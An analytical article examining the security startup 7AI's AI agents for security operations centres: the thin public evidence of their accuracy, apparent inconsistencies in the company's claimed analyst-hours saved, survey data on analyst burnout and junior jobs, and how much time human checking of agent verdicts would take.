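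One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. About half of the interviewees blamed such errors on missing context, and some doubted their own SOCs could supply the right data. This supports 7AI's effort to teach its agents what is normal for each customer. It also means an agent's record at one company is weak evidence of how well it will do at another with poorer data.

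The interviews record opinions, mostly from Western Europe and largely about general-purpose models, so they don't test specialised agents like 7AI's. But they offer another explanation for the speed that impressed Div. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that they would adopt the technology despite their concerns, and that competitive pressure left them few alternatives. A company under that pressure might give agents more work within months without trusting them much.

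### The evidence on 7AI's accuracy

No independent test of 7AI's accuracy appears to be public. The published figures come from the company and its customers, and few concern missed attacks.

In December 2025, CTech's *Cybereason founders' 7AI raises record $130 million Series A in breakneck rise* reported that 7AI's agents had completed more than 650,000 investigations and reduced false positives by up to 99%. That figure is a best case and doesn't count missed attacks, which are more dangerous than false positives. An agent could eliminate false positives by closing every alert, including those for real attacks. Div said in the article that the agents' accuracy was difficult for humans to match, but he gave no miss rate.

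By July 2026, 7AI had counted more than nine million investigations. By Div's own standard, that total measures volume but not the quality of the verdicts.

The following month Div appeared on stage at the Black Hat security conference with Adam Fletcher, the security chief of the investment firm Blackstone, to give what 7AI described as a demonstration of its agents "live in production". A large firm's willingness to appear has some value as a reference, but Blackstone's investment arm had joined 7AI's December funding round, and a demonstration can't show how many attacks the agents miss.

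A prospective customer can get better evidence by running 7AI's agents alongside its own analysts for a trial period, with planted attacks that neither 7AI's engineers nor the analysts know about. The analysts should reach their verdicts before they see the agents' verdicts, so that the agents' explanations can't sway them.

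## Analysts' workload, burnout and jobs

Div favors AI agents for the sake of analysts as well as for speed. In *302 Days from Stealth to the Largest Cybersecurity Series A in History*, Div (2025) describes "repetitive security work that burns out defenders and buries teams in false positives". He thinks people were never meant to do this work, and that companies can't hire fast enough to keep up with the alerts. His co-founder, Striem-Amit, uses the term "False-Positive Tariff" for the time, money and morale that companies lose to false positives.

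Hiring more analysts would not be enough to handle every alert, even if each took ten minutes instead of half an hour. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, estimates that a mid-sized company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working without breaks at that speed. A vendor sponsored the paper, but readers can check the arithmetic. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that a fully staffed SOC most often has two to ten people.

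Besides hiring more analysts or using agents, a team can fix its noisiest detection rules, which reduces the work for both people and agents. Striem-Amit himself blames security products for "exporting noise into the SOC".

### What wears security staff down

Surveys show that many security workers are exhausted, for several reasons. In the annual workforce study by the professional association ISC2 (2025), 47% of respondents felt overwhelmed by their workload, and 48% felt exhausted from trying to stay current on threats and new technologies. The study had over 16,000 respondents, according to Computer Weekly's *Constrained budgets left security teams short-handed in 2025* (2025), but it covers the whole profession, not only SOC analysts. Agents could handle alerts for analysts, who would then have another technology to keep up with.

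ISSA's *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* (2026), another professional association's survey, links the strain to a skills shortage. In it, 37% of respondents reported higher burnout and attrition as a result, and 42% reported heavier workloads. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), 47% named problems with alerts as a source of inefficiency in the SOC, but more named tool maintenance (59%) and tools that don't work well together (51%). Agents that query several systems at once might help with the last problem, but someone still has to maintain the connections.

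The evidence shows less turnover than talk of burnout suggests. Crowley's 2025 survey found that SOC staff most commonly stay for three to five years, although 62% of respondents said their employer did too little to keep good people. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked 444 people working in security operations what had worked best for retaining staff. Meaningful work was the most common answer (26%), followed by career progression (24%), training (16%) and money (14%).

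Those answers support Div's belief that analysts would rather hunt intruders than close false alarms. If career progression and training keep people in the job, an employer that automates the junior work also needs to give new analysts another way to advance, which Div says less about.

### Whether AI lightens the load

ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) is the most direct test of Div's promise. In May 2026, ISC2 surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over the previous year, 48% said AI had reduced their work-related stress, while 32% said it had increased it. Many also spent more time checking AI, with 63% spending more time reviewing its output and 65% spending more time deciding when to trust it. Time spent on hands-on tasks had fallen for 35% and risen for 32%.

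Supervising AI seems to contribute to the strain. Among people whose stress had risen, 74% were spending more time checking AI output, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. They were also more likely (34% to 23%) to say that their employer often expected them to act on AI output without understanding how the AI had produced it. These are correlations, and a badly run workplace could cause both the stress and the extra checking. Half of all respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an AI recommendation turns out to be wrong. An analyst on the loop may therefore do less tedious work but be accountable for far more decisions, most of them made by someone else's software.

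AI can also increase a security team's workload. OODA Loop's *AI Burnout Hits the People Charged With Defending Hospitals and Banks* describes Mairet, a former GitLab security engineer whose workload "exploded" as AI tools spread. Alerts increased, and AI-generated code kept introducing new vulnerabilities. Her team was pressed to use AI to be more productive, but this seemed only to slow it down. This is a single case, but a study outside security suggests a similar effect. *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) summarises research by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, who followed 200 employees of a US technology company from April to December 2025. Workers ran several agents in parallel and revived tasks they had long put off, because AI could handle them in the background.

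Whether agents reduce burnout depends on how managers use the time agents save. Managers can shorten the working day, have analysts investigate alerts the team used to ignore, or run the same SOC with fewer people.

### What 7AI's customers report

Div's answer is to "shift people up". His main example is the unnamed customer that expected agents to handle 95% of its alerts by the end of 2026, up from 25%. Div says its analysts now supervise the agents, hunt for threats and respond to incidents, and that the customer "tripled their team's capacity without adding headcount". He is the only source for these figures, and he doesn't explain how the customer measured capacity.

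Michael Baker, security chief at the large IT services company DXC Technology, told CRN that DXC had automated half of the work its SOC used to do by hand. He said it had moved Tier 1 and Tier 2 analysts, the two most junior grades, to more valuable work for customers, and was 80% quicker to pick up and triage a ticket.

On its website, 7AI quotes Baker on a different measure, an 80% reduction in Tier 1 analysts' time, but later on the same page it applies the figure to Tier 1 and Tier 2 time. DXC could have saved both 80% of its most junior analysts' time and half of the whole team's manual work, so the figures are compatible. But they aren't interchangeable, and an 80% quicker start doesn't necessarily mean 80% less labour.

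Baker's account is better evidence than an anonymous example because he is a named executive whose reputation is at risk if it is wrong. But DXC has a commercial interest, because it has sold a managed security service built on 7AI's agents since August 2025. Neither company has said how many analysts DXC moved, what they do now, or whether DXC has since hired fewer junior analysts.

### How much time supervision takes

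Neither case includes the time people spend checking the agents, which can determine how much work is left. In an invented example, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and a manual investigation takes 30 minutes. If agents handle 25% of the alerts, people spend 375 hours investigating the other 750. If agents handle 95%, people spend 25 hours investigating the other 50. The table adds the time needed to check the agents' 950 verdicts.

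| How people check the 950 verdicts | Investigating by hand | Checking | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 25 hours | 0 hours | 25 hours |
| Five minutes on one in ten | 25 hours | 8 hours | 33 hours |
| Five minutes on each | 25 hours | 79 hours | 104 hours |
| Full repeat of each investigation | 25 hours | 475 hours | 500 hours |

The team does far less work than before even if it briefly checks every verdict. If it repeats every investigation, it saves no time, because it spends the 500 hours the job would take without agents. Div's sceptical senior analysts could sustain their re-runs only on a sample of investigations or for a trial period.

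"Tripled capacity" could describe a team that checks its agents' verdicts or one that doesn't. By the same arithmetic, a team whose agents handle 25% of alerts can triple the alerts each person covers by raising that share to 75% with no checking, or to about 88% if someone spends five minutes on every verdict. Div's customer could be in either position, and going without checks carries much more risk.

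The example probably overstates how much work the agents save. It assumes that the last 50 alerts take 30 minutes each, but agents are likely to pass the hardest cases to analysts. At two hours each, those 50 alerts would take 100 hours instead of 25.

It also assumes that people would otherwise have investigated every alert. A team of ten has only 80 working hours a day, so it couldn't have been spending 375 hours a day on them. Agents would let that team cover alerts it used to ignore, which would improve security, but they wouldn't free 350 hours of staff time a day.

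### The hours 7AI says it saved

7AI's published savings have the same weakness. In August 2025, 7AI (2025) said its agents had processed over 568,000 alerts and saved more than 224,000 analyst hours, worth $11.2 million. That is about 24 minutes an alert and exactly $50 an hour. The release equates the hours to 112 years of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. Such round numbers suggest that 7AI multiplied its activity by assumed rates rather than measuring how customers' staff spent their time.

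Two earlier announcements strengthen that suspicion. *7AI Saves 34 Analyst Years in 80 Days* (Burke, 2025) gave totals for April, and 7AI (2025) gave new totals in July.

| Announcement | Alerts | Hours saved | Minutes per alert | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 178,000 | 68,000 | 23 | $50 |
| July 2025 | 360,000 | 64,000 | 11 | $112 to $130 |
| August 2025 | 568,000 | 224,000 | 24 | $50 |

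Between April and July, the number of alerts doubled while the total hours saved fell by 4,000, which can't happen to a running total unless the counting method changes. The July release also mentions 128,000 investigations, so its 64,000 hours come to exactly half an hour each. From July to August, the hours more than tripled, although the alerts grew by only 58%. 7AI seems to have credited its agents with more time in April and August, perhaps by counting alerts that never needed a full investigation.

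In April, Burke forecast that 7AI would save customers over two million hours and $100 million by the end of 2025. In December, 7AI (2025) said customers had saved 30 minutes to 2.5 hours on each of its 650,000 investigations, but it gave no total. Those figures imply 325,000 to 1.6 million hours, worth $16 million to $81 million at $50 an hour. Even the top of that range is below the forecast, with less than a month of the year left.

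7AI's customers may still save time. A customer can find out how much by recording its analysts' hours before and after installing the agents, including the hours spent supervising them.

### Replacement by another name

The Wall Street Journal described 7AI as "a startup replacing human cybersecurity analysts with AI 'agents'", and 7AI displays that sentence on its website as a mark of recognition. Further down the same page, 7AI promises "Not replacing analysts—elevating them", but it also writes "Replaced Tier 1 SOC functions" under a quotation from the security chief of Duck Creek, a customer. A company can automate a function and keep the people who performed it, which is what Div says happens. But the page appeals both to managers who want to keep their analysts and to those who want to do without them.

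Div has rejected the second reading since 7AI's launch. He and Burke consider eliminating analysts the wrong approach, according to the notes for their Resilient Cyber podcast episode, *Agentic AI & the Future of Cyber*. However, Div's examples concern analysts who already have jobs. A team that triples its capacity without hiring has kept all its analysts, but it may also have dropped jobs it would otherwise have advertised.

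It is hard to know whether those posts would ever have existed, since few companies could afford to triple their SOC. Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, argues in CRN's *Why Cybersecurity Jobs Are Likely To Resist AI Layoff Pressures* that the industry was already short of three million people, so automation fills a gap and gives defenders "a fighting chance". His argument works best for experienced staff, because employers have less trouble finding applicants for junior posts.

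In SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), a survey of 947 respondents worldwide, only 4% said entry-level jobs were the hardest to fill, while 72% named mid-level, senior or expert ones. Respondents most often named SOC and security analysts (32%) as roles that AI had reduced, while 39% reported no reductions in any role. SANS leaders explained in SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) that these reductions can include hiring freezes and merged roles as well as layoffs. The SANS report labels the same data as roles whose tasks AI is changing, so the 32% isn't a count of lost jobs. Fewer than one in five respondents listed smaller headcount among AI's main effects, and about half listed less time on manual analysis.

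Security professionals' views on how AI affects junior jobs have hardened over the past year. In ISC2's (2025) survey of 436 professionals, more than half expected AI to reduce demand for junior staff, but 44% said it had not yet affected their organisation's hiring, according to Datacentre Solutions' *The rise of AI in cybersecurity* (2025). By May 2026, 56% of ISC2's respondents said AI had already reduced the need for entry-level roles, and 12% said it had increased it. In the same survey, 53% believed AI was creating new kinds of entry-level work. The later survey covered only people who use AI, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

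AI is only one cause of the weak job market for junior staff. *Why AI Can't Replace Cybersecurity Analysts* (2025), a blog post by a practitioner who mentors job seekers, also blames economic uncertainty and training courses that exaggerated the shortage of staff. A beginner who can't find work in 2026 may be held back by budget cuts, competition from other graduates or the use of AI agents, and the surveys can't separate these causes.

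### Who will supervise the agents later

Fewer junior jobs would be a problem for employers as well as applicants, because analysts have traditionally learned to recognise attacks by working through many false alarms. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, Gartner's Jeremy D'Hoinne and Pete Shoard argue that with less entry-level work, junior staff will struggle to gain the experience they need to become threat hunters or senior incident responders. Div wants to move analysts into those jobs.

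D'Hoinne and Shoard predict that a third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year by 2028. In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Shoard gives Gartner's forecast that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Neither article explains how Gartner reached its number, so both forecasts are best read as expert guesses. It is still plausible that hiring fewer beginners would lead to a shortage of senior analysts. SANS counts people as senior after ten years, so a company that stops hiring beginners in 2026 might not notice the missing seniors until the mid-2030s.

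Shoard also expects expertise to concentrate at vendors and outsourced providers. That would suit 7AI, which sells its engineers' services along with its agents. A customer that no longer trains analysts would find it harder to judge 7AI's work or to leave the company.

Div's reply that agents free people for better work is convincing for an analyst with five years of experience, but it doesn't explain how beginners would get that experience. Soudry's advice to treat a new agent like a junior analyst illustrates the problem, because the agent then gets the training that beginners used to get.

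Google Cloud's security chief, Chris Betz, says in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026) that agents change "the starting line" for junior analysts, who will set strategy, define how much risk the organisation accepts, and verify automated actions. He wants people to be able to understand any defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30. Future senior responders would learn by deciding how much autonomy each agent gets and by attacking the agents in tests before deployment.

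Google sells security agents too, and parts of this plan seem to require judgement that beginners are still acquiring. Someone who has never investigated a break-in is poorly placed to decide how much risk a company should accept. A minute may be enough to understand an agent's explanation, and it would cut the 79 hours of checking in the example to about 16, but a novice would have little chance to notice what the agent failed to check. Testing agents with simulated attacks is better training, because trainees have to learn how attacks work and find out afterwards whether they and the agent were right.

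Cicero, in *Efficiency Today, Vulnerability Tomorrow*, proposes a similar role, in which juniors audit and tune AI instead of sorting alerts. This fits Gartner's forecast, quoted in Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, that security operations teams will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028. An auditor still needs to know what a good investigation looks like, and 62% of respondents to ISC2's 2026 survey disagreed that AI had reduced the need for basic security skills. ISC2 and SANS sell training or certification, so they have a reason to stress the need for these skills.

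D'Hoinne and Shoard recommend regular manual verification as part of training. In the 1,000-alert example, suppose ten junior analysts each investigate eight alerts a day by hand before seeing the agent's verdict. That takes 40 hours, only about a ninth of the 350 hours the agents save in theory. The juniors get practice on real cases, and a senior analyst who reviews the disagreements gets an independent check on 80 of the agents' verdicts. Most of those alerts would be harmless, so the team should include some planted attacks.

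This would require managers to keep paying people for work an agent can do faster. It also conflicts with Div's wish to relieve people of all repetitive investigations, although eight alerts a day is a far lighter load than the queue he wants to eliminate.
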